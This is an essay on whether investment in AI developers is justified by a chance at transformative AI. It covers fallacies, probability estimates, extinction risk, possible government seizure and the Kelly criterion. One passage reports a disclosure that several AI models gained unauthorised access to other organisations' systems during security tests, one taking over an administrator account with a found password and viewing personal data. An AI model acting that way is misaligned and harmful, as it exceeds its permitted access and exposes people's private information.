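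AI Now does offer some evidence about the odds, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is more than a year and a half old, and the field has moved very quickly since. Even taken at face value, it doesn't settle the investment question, because a researcher who thinks AGI has a 10% chance would call it unlikely, and 10% was enough to justify buying the shares in the example above. Sceptics therefore need to estimate the probability of AGI, just as enthusiasts do.

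### Dismissing costs and competitors

In a couple of conversations with current or former OpenAI employees, Smith raised ordinary business worries. Each use of OpenAI's models cost the company a lot, it depended on other companies for much of what it needed, and rivals' products might become interchangeable with its own. The employees answered that none of this mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith called this "Pascal's Wager", not a business model.

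The seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is wise to live as a believer, because the reward is infinite if God exists and believing requires little sacrifice. His argument is about how to act, not whether God exists, so it is not an appeal to consequences in the strict sense. Smith's comparison reveals a different weakness, which is that a large enough prize seems to outweigh every other consideration, however small the chance of winning. Whether a huge payoff can make up for a tiny chance is a question about expected value.

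The employees' answer, as Smith reports it, also has the form of a valid argument. If OpenAI will be first to AGI, and being first makes costs and competitors irrelevant, then costs and competitors are irrelevant. Both premises need support, though, and costs and competitors affect whether the first is true. A company that pays more than its rivals for computing can train fewer or smaller models with the same money, and if it runs out of money, it won't reach AGI at all. *The Comprehensive Case Against OpenAI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's losses matter because AGI research is "a long game". So the employees were using their forecast of OpenAI's success to dismiss some of the evidence about whether it will succeed.

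It is sometimes reasonable to put a question aside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who insists on settling another issue first is not dodging the question if the answer really depends on that issue. A chess player who can force checkmate in two moves need not worry about losing a pawn. OpenAI's supporters would have to show that the company is in a similar position.

Being first to build AGI would make costs irrelevant only if it gave a company a sudden and overwhelming lead. If AGI means AI that outdoes people at reasoning or replaces most human jobs, a rival could build a similar system a few months later and compete on price, so costs would matter a great deal. But Smith finds that some people in the field use the word for a godlike intelligence that appears suddenly and gives its maker control of the economy.

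Smith thought in January 2026 that nothing seen so far suggested such a lead would arrive overnight. Because this was a judgement about evidence, a supporter could answer it with better evidence, but not by saying that controlling the economy would be extremely profitable.

Smith's account rests on a few private conversations, so it shows how some people close to OpenAI think, not what the company tells investors. Smith also doubts that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the other large investors are counting on a "machine god". By late 2025 Altman was defending the spending with forecasts of revenue growth, which raise questions about costs and competitors.

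The same habit appears outside finance. AI Now reports that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate a solution to climate change, and that AGI has the best chance of finding one. Schmidt is comparing two courses of action, so his argument is a practical one and not a fallacy in form. But to support it, he would need to estimate how likely AGI is to solve the problem, and how soon, and weigh that against the emissions from data centres in the meantime.

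### Expecting success because failure would be terrible

People also appeal to consequences when a failure would be too painful to accept. Van Eemeren and Garssen give an example from a history of the Second World War. After the German defeat at Stalingrad, a captured airman told his interrogators, "We have got to believe that Germany will win the war", and asked what use there would be in going on otherwise. The airman may have needed that belief to keep going, but it didn't make a German victory more likely.

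The equivalent for AI would be to say that the leading developers must succeed because so many people have so much money in them. Smith writes that if OpenAI failed, many investors would take losses and investment in American AI might slow for a time, which could let Chinese companies take the lead. Smith presents this as a reason to worry about OpenAI's prospects, and treating it as a reason to be confident in them would be the airman's mistake.

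The harm that a company's failure would cause can sometimes make the failure less likely, if it gives a powerful institution a motive to step in. AI Now argues that the American government under both Biden and Trump has acted as the industry's "chief enabler", ready to help through investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation. A supplier that has lent money to an AI developer might also rather lend more money than see the developer close.

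An investor who expects fear of a company's failure to prompt a rescue needs evidence that the government or the supplier would act in time and on a large enough scale. The terms of the rescue also matter, because a rescuer might keep the company's models running and its staff employed while taking most of the ownership from existing shareholders. Those shareholders could lose most of their investment even though the company survived.

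Pichai's defence of Alphabet's spending also begins with the harm of falling behind. This objection doesn't apply to it because Pichai is arguing about what Alphabet should do and isn't predicting that the spending will earn a profit.

### Why valuation has to consider consequences

Defenders of the transformative-AI thesis can correctly reply that a share is a claim on future money, so valuing one requires thinking about consequences. A critic who objects only that investors consider how much transformative AI might pay has mistaken a practical argument for a fallacy.

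A company's value consists largely of the money its owners can expect to receive, so a forecast of that money is direct evidence about the value. This can be confusing because "this company is worth $1.5 trillion" sounds like a statement of fact, and the logicians' rule is that good consequences can't establish a fact. But the rule applies to a different argument, such as that the price must be right because pension funds would suffer if it were wrong. The funds' losses would result from the price being wrong, and they aren't evidence about whether it is.

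Critics are also wrong to accuse every buyer of wishful thinking, since someone can buy the shares while expecting to lose the money. The reply shows that the payoff belongs in the calculation, but the defender still has to estimate the other numbers, including the chance of success.

### When funding raises the chance of success

Another reply is that expecting an AI developer to succeed can help it succeed. Investors who expect success give the developer money. It uses the money to buy more compute and train better models, which improve its chances. AI Now, though a critic, says the current generation of AI follows the rule that more data and computing power lead to better performance. Smith thinks that talk of building a god probably helped OpenAI recruit very ambitious engineers, especially in its early days.

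Believing in a company can affect whether it succeeds, which complicates the usual account of the fallacy. Believing that it will rain, by contrast, has no effect on the weather, so the benefits of the belief are not evidence that it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who picks students at random and tells them that they will do much better in future. Some probably will, because of the prediction. According to the entry, the error is to think that the teacher had noticed something about the students.

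The reply therefore works only if the money raises the chance of success by enough. Suppose that success would be worth $5 trillion today and that a company wants to spend $100 billion. If the money raises its chance of success from 3% to 6%, it adds $150 billion of expected value and is worth spending. If it raises the chance only to 4%, it adds $50 billion, half of what the company spends, even though the prize is the same.

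Competition reduces the effect. If two rivals each raise another $100 billion, both may build better models without either gaining on the other. Customers would benefit, and the world might get transformative AI sooner, but the shareholders of both companies could be worse off than if neither had spent the money.

The spending may also fail to produce the intended result. AI Now points to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US government programme of the 1980s that spent about $1 billion on ambitious advances in AI and failed by its own standards. Like today's AI companies, it relied on more computing power and data. The comparison is a useful warning, but it isn't close, because today's methods already produce models that people pay for, and Anthropic takes in $1 billion in less than a week.

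When a company's chances depend on funding, they also depend on whether investors expect each other to keep funding it. While most of them do, the company can afford to continue and its price may be reasonable, but if that expectation changes, its chances fall and the same price becomes too high, even though the technology hasn't changed. McDonald warns that money feels abundant now and won't always. So the reply gives investors a reason to fund a developer together, but each of them also has to include the risk that the others will stop when estimating its chance of success.

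### A bad argument for a price that may be right

If the critics are right that someone has defended a company's price only by citing the size of the potential payoff, it doesn't follow that the price is too high. Concluding that a claim is false because someone argued for it badly is itself a fallacy, known as the argument from fallacy. For example, someone who predicted in early 2023 that Anthropic would one day be valued at more than $1 trillion, on the grounds that this would be wonderful for humanity, would have been right despite giving a worthless reason.

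A critic who thinks a price is too high therefore needs separate evidence, such as a low chance of success, strong competitors or a need for more money than investors will provide. The critic also has to justify the charge of fallacy, because the burden of proof falls on whoever makes it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same source cautions that many arguments that seem to fit the name of a fallacy turn out to be reasonable when examined.

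None of this helps a defender show that the price is right. An investor with no good argument either way has no reason to buy the shares at that price, but also no reason to bet that they will fall. Someone who makes that bet is making a forecast too, and has to support it with evidence about the company.

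## The conditions between transformative AI and a return to shareholders

Suppose an investor buys shares in an AI developer because AGI would be enormously valuable. For the investment to pay off, someone has to build AGI, and soon enough for the investor to benefit. The builder has to be a company whose shares are on sale today, and the investor has to pick that company. Humanity has to survive. Money and property still have to matter, and governments have to let the owners keep a large part of the gains.

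This list comes from *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, an essay in Alexashenko's personal newsletter. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *How the Hell*, gives the author's full name as Sergey Alexashenko. The essay is undated, but Alexashenko probably wrote it in 2024, because it mentions a 50-year wait for AGI alongside a forecast for 2074. It responds to a dispute between a hedge fund manager, who thought AI companies earned far too little to justify the investment in them, and someone who thought AGI would be worth any amount of investment. Alexashenko tested the claim about AGI by guessing how likely each condition was.

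| Condition | Guess | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI companies build AGI by 2040 | 70% | Investors will probably lose patience with companies such as OpenAI after that |
| The investor picks the right company | 20% | There are about five leading laboratories, with equal chances |
| Humanity survives | 80% | This is a middle figure among people whom Alexashenko finds reasonable |
| Money still exists | 90% | People will still compete for things that AI can't multiply, such as land |
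| Governments let the owners keep enough | 20% | No government would let one company's shareholders own nearly everything |

The chance that all five come true is

0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.02, or 2%.

These are one commentator's guesses. Alexashenko invites readers to substitute their own, and says the last one rests on "vibes alone".

### What a 2% chance requires

With a 2% chance of being paid, an investor needs a payoff worth 50 times the price. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would therefore need a payoff worth $75 trillion today. If the money came in ten years and the investor wanted 15% a year, it would have to be about $303 trillion:

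($1.5 trillion ÷ 0.02) × 1.15¹⁰ ≈ $303 trillion

At 10% a year it would be about $195 trillion. The lower rate may be fairer here, since the 2% already allows for failure.

A company worth $303 trillion at 20 times its annual profit would earn about $15 trillion a year, roughly 15% of world output in 2023. Believers in AGI have even larger sums in mind, and Alexashenko wonders whether it would be worth $1 quadrillion ($1,000 trillion) or ten times that. If it were worth $1 quadrillion, shareholders would need to keep about 30% of that value to have $303 trillion. Alexashenko accepts that a 2% chance could still be a good bet in theory, but doubts that many people would put much of their money on it.

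An investor could buy all five laboratories instead of trying to pick the winner, which would raise the chance of a payoff to about 10%. But if each cost $1.5 trillion, all five would cost $7.5 trillion, and the payoff would still have to be worth $75 trillion to justify the price. Owning all five makes a total loss less likely but doesn't make the shares better value.

Investors may not even be able to buy all five separately from other businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so investing in it also means buying a search and advertising business, and xAI is part of SpaceX. The eventual winner might also be a company that doesn't exist yet. Someone who bought a stake in every leading laboratory in 2019 would have missed Anthropic, founded in 2021.

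### Problems with multiplying the conditions

Multiplying probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose someone estimates a 20% chance that shareholders will get to keep a fortune from AGI once a company has built it. Shareholders can't keep a fortune if everyone is dead or money has disappeared, so the 20% already allows for both dangers, and multiplying it by 0.8 and 0.9 would count them twice. Without the double counting, the chance is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2.8%, and the payoff needed today falls from $75 trillion to about $54 trillion. Alexashenko doesn't say whether the last guess already allows for these dangers.

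In 2023, the sceptics Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4% by multiplying a longer chain of ten probabilities, which ranged from 16% for running AGI at less than $25 an hour to 95% for avoiding a severe depression. They admitted that multiplying so many numbers is "almost fated to produce low odds". If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is only 11%, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

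They named two errors to look for in such a chain: overlooking other routes to the same result, and estimating a step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. They believed they had avoided both. Assuming the earlier steps doesn't always raise the odds of a later one. They thought, for example, that the approach of AGI would make regulation and war much more likely, because people would fear for their jobs and rival countries for their security.

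Another weakness of the 2% estimate is that it treats success as all or nothing. The last guess is the chance that owners will keep enough to justify "any amount" of investment, but they might keep less and still do very well. Suppose there is about a 10% chance that everything else goes right, and that governments then let the owners keep either $300 trillion, with a 20% chance, or $30 trillion, with an 80% chance. If the money comes in ten years and the discount rate is 15%, the larger payoff adds about $1.5 trillion to the company's value today. The smaller payoff, which an all-or-nothing estimate would leave out, adds another $0.6 trillion.

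The estimate also leaves out ordinary profits, which matter much more now than they did in 2024. If Anthropic's existing business accounts for $500 billion of its price, AGI has to justify only the other $1 trillion. At a 2% chance, the payoff would have to be worth $50 trillion today.

The answer is most sensitive to the two guesses of 20%. If the chance that governments let owners keep enough were 50% rather than 20%, the overall chance would be 5% and the payoff needed today would fall to about $30 trillion. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90% would bring the overall chance to only about 2.3%.

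### How close transformative AI is

There is far more evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2040 than about any of the other conditions. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September.

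The biggest surprise was in original mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize problems, which are worth $1 million each. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

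These proofs show that AI can produce new ideas, which many people had doubted. They are weaker evidence that AI will soon do most human work. A computer can check every step of a proof, so an AI can test each attempt and try again if it fails. Much paid work has no such check, and the person doing it has to work out what a client wants.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a closer test of whether AI can do paid work. It gave AI agents projects that freelancers had been paid to do and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The leading model still fell short on nearly 60% of the projects, and freelance computer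 work is only part of what people do for a living. But that increase in 13 months makes it hard to argue that AI can only do tests and puzzles.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) also found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In that well-known scenario, AI takes over programming and then becomes far more capable than people during 2027. At the 65% rate, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before allowing for AI's own help with research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and research staff to delay it. By July, their preliminary figure for the pace of progress was 75%.

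The timing depends heavily on how much AI speeds up the making of better AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting this at the core of its plan. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said at the end of November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither shows that progress is about to speed up greatly.

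The economy shows little sign yet of being transformed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which was at the low end of the range for the previous two years. If AI were already doing a large share of human work, each hour people still worked would produce far more. Todd also finds no large effect on national output or employment so far, but had not expected one by now.

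The productivity figures are evidence that the transformation has not begun, but only weak evidence against its arriving by 2040, because firms take time to change how they work. Alexashenko's 70% looks reasonable given the evidence in 2026, and may be too low. A payoff in the next three or four years is much less certain, and a delay would reduce its value to shareholders. Todd found that developments AI company leaders predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If a payoff promised in four years took three times as long, it would be worth about a third as much today at a 15% discount rate.

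### What better models can't show

Even if AGI by 2040 were certain, Alexashenko's other guesses would give the investor only a 2.9% chance of being paid. News of a better model or a famous proof can't raise the overall chance above 2.9% unless it also changes one of those other guesses. Test scores are evidence about what AI can do, but not about what a legislature will tax or whether money will keep its meaning.

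Progress in AI can even make it harder to pick the winning company. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a major conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes both. The proofs are strong evidence that AI is becoming very capable, but two rivals released the same result on the same day. Anthropic currently has a clear lead on the Remote Labor Index, though leads in this industry have not lasted long. Whether any company could keep its prices up against such rivals is a separate question about revenue.

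More capable AI may also make the later conditions less likely to be met. A system that can do most human work could do more damage if it went wrong, and governments would have more reason to take control of it.

### Whether humanity survives

Some of the people building AI think it could kill everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of extinction at more than 10%. Alexashenko's 20% is within Amodei's range.

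Extinction would wipe out the return on every investment, including AI shares. The risk is therefore a reason to save less and spend more now, but not a reason to prefer a supermarket chain to Anthropic. Someone who has already decided to invest and is only comparing companies can reasonably leave extinction out of the calculation for both. That would raise Alexashenko's 2% to 2.5%.

A disaster that people survived could ruin the company responsible while other businesses carried on. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One model used a password it had found to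 take over an administrator's account, and then saw someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own, but similar behaviour by a much more capable system could lead to lawsuits or a forced shutdown.

Trying to build AGI sooner may also make it less safe. Mills reports that Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the most capable models, and that these models may improve faster than its safety measures. If so, raising a company's chance of being first lowers the chance that its shareholders live to benefit, and an estimate that treats these chances as independent will be too high.

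### What the money would buy

OpenAI once warned investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Alexashenko thinks money would probably survive because some things would stay scarce. Even if AI made labour and machines almost free, more people would want a Manhattan townhouse than could have one, and people would need some way to decide who got one.

Even if money survives, a large gain may buy less than it seems to. If AI makes many shareholders rich at once, they will bid against each other for land and whatever else AI can't produce. Someone whose shares rise tenfold while Manhattan houses become five times as expensive can buy only twice as much housing as before. Goods that AI makes cheaply would be much easier to afford even for people without shares, so they would be a poor reason to have invested.

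People who live on their wages might sensibly buy some AI shares as insurance, even at a price that looks too high on expected value alone. If AI does most human work, many of them could lose their income, and a dollar from those shares would be worth more to them than a dollar is today. This works only if the shares pay out when the jobs disappear, which depends on whether shareholders can keep the profits.

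### Whether governments would let shareholders keep it

Governments already tax profits, and they would have more reason to take a larger share as the profits grew. Mass unemployment alongside the largest private fortune in history would create strong pressure to share the money. Alexashenko expects owners would be allowed to become rich, but not "quadrillion dollars rich".

Politicians have begun to discuss this while the companies are still small by comparison. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put it into a public investment fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). If investors were sure that such a law would take half their shares, the payoff needed to justify a $1.5 trillion price at 2% odds would double from $75 trillion to $150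 trillion. President Trump, who usually opposes Sanders, also showed interest in partial public ownership that month, telling reporters "It would be a beautiful thing," as quoted in Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, which should protect shareholders. But Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, describes how the government might take control of Anthropic without buying most of the company.

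To take control of an ordinary company with 100 million shares at $2 each, the government would have to pay about $102 million for 51% of them. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes two special classes of stock that carry votes but no right to profits. A trust elects most of the directors through one class, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through the other. Porcaro suggests that the government could seize only these shares, and that fair compensation for them might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to sell its stock.

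The other shareholders would still own their stock, but the government could run the company for purposes other than profit. Porcaro thinks these shareholders might have a surprisingly weak claim for compensation, because a public benefit corporation's directors don't have to maximise shareholders' returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this legal status alone might lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

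Porcaro presents the seizure as a hypothesis and thinks it may be unlikely soon. Shareholders would sue, and engineers might leave. A court could object to the legal method because it is new, or rule that the president needed approval from Congress. The government might also hold back to avoid scaring off the investors who pay for new data centres.

The US government has already taken smaller steps against Anthropic. In February 2026, Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, Nolan reports. In June, Anthropic staff went to Washington to argue against an export control on its models,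 according to Fortune (2026). David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told the magazine that investors should have expected the government to step in once companies had built something powerful enough to scare people.

Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter despite these disputes. The disputes are a poor guide to what a government would do about a company earning $15 trillion a year. At that size, a larger gain might not make shareholders any richer. If governments left the owners 30% of a $100 trillion gain but only 3% of a $1,000 trillion gain, the owners would keep $30 trillion either way. An investor who assumed a 30% share in both cases would overvalue the larger gain tenfold.

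## How much to stake on a small chance of a very large payoff

An investor might still conclude, after weighing these conditions, that an AI developer's shares are worth more than they cost. That would be a reason to buy some, but it wouldn't determine how many, because expected value doesn't reflect how much of the investor's money is at risk. A bet can have an excellent expected value and still ruin almost everyone who puts all their savings into it.

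### The St. Petersburg game

The standard example is a puzzle that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

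½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so someone who went by expected value alone would pay any price to play, even though three in four players win $4 or less.

One reply is that nearly all of the game's supposed value comes from prizes that nobody could pay. *The Petersburg Paradox* (Shapley, 1972) argues that no rational person would believe the offer. If the bank has $1 trillion and hands all of it to anyone who is owed more, the game is worth only about $41. If the bank had a thousand times as much, the game would be worth only $10 more.

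### Growth that never stops

In 1957 the economist David Durand pointed out that investors in fast-growing companies face much the same puzzle. Chew (2022), in *St Petersburg Paradox*, reprints long extracts from the article, *Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox*. Investors often value a company whose payments to its owners will grow at a steady rate for ever with this formula:

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

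If a company will pay out $1 billion next year, its payments grow at 5% a year forever, and the discount rate is 10%, the company is worth $20 billion. At 9% growth it is worth $100 billion, and at 9.9% it is worth $1 trillion. As growth gets closer to 10%, the value rises without limit. In *Some Problems of Growth and Appreciation*, a chapter of a book on bank shares, Durand (1957) thought this cast considerable doubt on using the method for companies with high growth rates.

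Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2014), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing*, show why valuing a growing company matches the problem of valuing the St. Petersburg coin game. Discounting at 10% a year has the same effect on value as a one in eleven chance each year that the payments stop for good. The company's owner is in effect playing a game that could end in any year but pays a bit more each year it continues. If the payments also grow by 10% a year, every future year adds as much value as the one before, just as every flip of the coin adds another dollar.

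AI developers' revenue is growing much faster than any discount rate. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026. In less than five years at that pace, its yearly revenue would pass $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy in 2023. So the growth has to slow, and the company's value depends mostly on when and by how much.

Durand attributed the slowdown to the limited amount of money a company can invest at unusually high returns, so the main problem in valuing it is estimating how long those returns will last. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto add that success attracts competitors, who pull a company's growth back towards that of the economy. In their model, the long-run growth rate affects the value far more than the current rate, so one very strong quarter is weak evidence of what the shares are worth.

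Transformative AI would make the limit harder to estimate, because the economy might grow much faster than it does now. But the discount rate would probably rise too, since investors who could earn more elsewhere would demand a higher return from an AI company.

Durand concluded that the problem "offers no great hope of a satisfactory solution", a line quoted in Graham (1957), the investor Benjamin Graham's article on valuing growth shares. After technology shares crashed in 2000, Székely and Richards returned to Durand's argument in *The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000*.

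### The Kelly rule

An investor who has a sound estimate of a company's value still has to decide how much to buy. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack, Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, Thorp (1997) separates the gambler's problem of finding favourable bets from that of deciding how much to put on each.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, had already argued that the St. Petersburg game is worth more to a rich player than to a poor one, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has many. Durand reports Bernoulli's rough estimates of the game's value, about 3 ducats for someone with 10 ducats and about 6 for someone with 1,000. Durand also describes later work by W.A. Whitworth, who assumed that a prudent gambler risks a constant share of their money rather than a fixed amount.

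In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) worked out what share of their wealth a gambler should stake if they get advance news of baseball results over an unreliable wire. Betting everything on each game would give the highest expected wealth, but a gambler who kept doing so would eventually go broke. Kelly looked for the share that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. If the news is right 60% of the time and the bets pay even money, the gambler should stake 20% of their wealth each time.

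For a bet that has a probability p of winning b times the stake, and otherwise loses all of it, the rule is

share of wealth to stake = p − (1 − p)/b

Suppose a bet has a 2% chance of winning 100 times the stake. Its expected gain is 0.02 × $100 − 0.98 × $1, or $1.02 for every dollar staked. Few investments look likely to gain that much, but the Kelly criterion gives a stake of only 0.02 − 0.98/100, or about 1% of the investor's wealth.

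The table shows what happens to people who make this bet 100 times in a row. The typical player wins twice.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Average wealth at the end | Typical player's wealth at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 times the starting amount | 1.5 times the starting amount |
| 10% | About 16,500 times the starting amount | 0.4% of the starting amount |

The players who stake 10% do far better on average, but only because a tiny number of them become extremely rich. Most lose nearly everything. Anyone who stakes more than about 2.5% each time is likely to get poorer in the long run, even though every bet has a positive expected value.

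The Kelly share is also never larger than the chance of winning, however large the prize. An investor who thinks an AI developer has a 2% chance of success should put less than 2% of their wealth into it, even if success would pay a quadrillion dollars. If the price is so high that the bet only breaks even on average, the share is zero.

These results depend heavily on the estimated odds. If the true chance in the example is 1% rather than 2%, the right stake falls from about 1% of wealth to 0.01%. An estimate built from guesses, like Alexashenko's 2%, could easily be wrong by that much. Ziemba, who has studied how the rule performs for investors, warns that people who overestimate their chances can bet too much and go bankrupt.

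Kelly's argument is about a long series of bets. Buying shares in one AI company is usually one bet in such a series, since most people invest for decades. Those who lose everything on one company have nothing left to invest in the next. But nobody invests forever, and Kelly accepted that if the betting stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the best stake would depend on how the gambler felt about being broke or having a fortune. The rule is therefore better treated as a warning about large stakes than as an exact instruction.

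### A fund, a single large holding and the company itself

A venture fund buys small stakes in many young companies. If it spreads its money equally over 100 companies, each with an independent 2% chance of paying 100 times the stake, it has an 87% chance of at least one success, which is enough to return all the money. An investor who puts everything into one of these companies has the same expected gain per dollar but a 98% chance of losing it all.

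The fund's safety depends on its companies succeeding or failing independently. A fund that held 100 AI companies would be much less safe, because a general disappointment with AI could cause most of them to fail at once.

Kelly describes a case in which maximising expected value is the right policy. A gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He can't ruin himself, so he should put each dollar on whatever has the highest expected gain. A pension fund that commits a small fixed sum to risky companies every year is in a similar position. An employee whose savings are nearly all in their employer's shares could lose almost everything, so they may be wise to sell some even if they are sure the price is too low.

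An AI developer can't spread its risks as a fund can. If it has to bet its survival on each of five generations of models, with an 80% chance of success each time, its chance of getting through all five is 33%, unless someone gives it more money after a failure. Kelly also assumed that the gambler could vary the size of each bet, which is difficult for a company that has signed contracts for years of computing capacity.

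The company's shareholders may still want it to take the risk. If each has only 1% of their wealth in the company, they would lose little if it failed, and they can reasonably prefer the plan with the highest expected value. The same plan can be too risky for employees, and for suppliers that depend on the company's orders, because they have more to lose.

### Pascal's Wager and Pascal's mugging

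Pascal's Wager has the same structure as the St. Petersburg game, except that the prize itself is infinite. Any chance above zero that God exists, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, whether that chance is 50% or one in a billion.

Pascal's mugging leads to a similar result with finite prizes. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back much more the next day. Suppose the wallet contains $100 and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the mugger will keep his word. A promise of $1 million is then worth only $1, and Pascal should refuse. But the mugger can raise the offer to $1 billion, which would be worth $1,000 if Pascal's estimate stayed the same.

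A sensible victim would lower the estimated chance of being paid as the promise grew, because a stranger is less likely to have $1 billion than $1 million. Investors can treat companies the same way. If a company raises its forecast of the eventual market from $1 trillion to $1,000 trillion, investors should lower their estimate of the chance that the forecast will come true, perhaps by more than a thousandfold.

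Another reply to Pascal is that different gods might offer the same reward to different people, with one favouring Catholics and another favouring honest atheists. If each reward is infinite, Pascal's reasoning supports each choice equally. Several AI laboratories could likewise each claim a chance at an unlimited prize, so the size of the prize would be no reason to buy shares in OpenAI instead of Anthropic or Safe Superintelligence. The loss could also be unlimited, if the money helped to build an AI that killed everyone.

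This reply is weaker when the prizes are finite. An investor can then compare the laboratories' chances and prices, and may find one a better buy than the others. The existence of rivals also doesn't show that the investor should avoid them all. It does limit their odds, because if only one company can win, five companies can't each have a 30% chance.

The comparison with Pascal holds only if the chance is tiny. The table uses Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation and assumes the company would be worth nothing if it failed.

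| Chance of success | Payoff needed, in today's value | Compared with world output of $100 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $7.5 trillion | Less than a month's output |
| 2% | $75 trillion | Nine months' output |
| One in a million | $1.5 million trillion | 15,000 years' output |

If the chance of the payoff is 20%, this is an ordinary risky investment. The payoff needs to be five times the price, and an investor can ask what profits would produce it and compare the estimated odds with how often similar companies have succeeded. If the chance is one in a million, the payoff needed is more than an economy could plausibly provide, and no track record could distinguish that chance from one in a billion.

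The Kelly rule also recommends very different stakes in the two situations. A 20% chance of winning nine times the stake has an expected gain of $1 per dollar staked, almost the same as the 2% bet described above. But an investor following the rule would stake about 11% of their wealth on it, compared with 1% on the earlier bet.

So Smith's charge that some OpenAI employees were making Pascal's Wager is fair if they would give the same answer whatever the odds, but it does not apply to an investor who has good evidence for a 20% chance and would sell if the chance fell to 5%.

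### Why uncertain growth can be worth more

There are also serious arguments for paying more than a cautious forecast would suggest. One uses the same formula that troubled Durand. With a discount rate of 12% and growth known to be 2% a year, a company is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.02), or 10 times next year's cash flow. If growth is instead equally likely to be −6% or 10%, the average is still 2%, but the company is worth 5.6 times next year's cash flow in the first case and 50 times in the second. The average of those values is about 28 times, so uncertainty about growth nearly triples the company's value.

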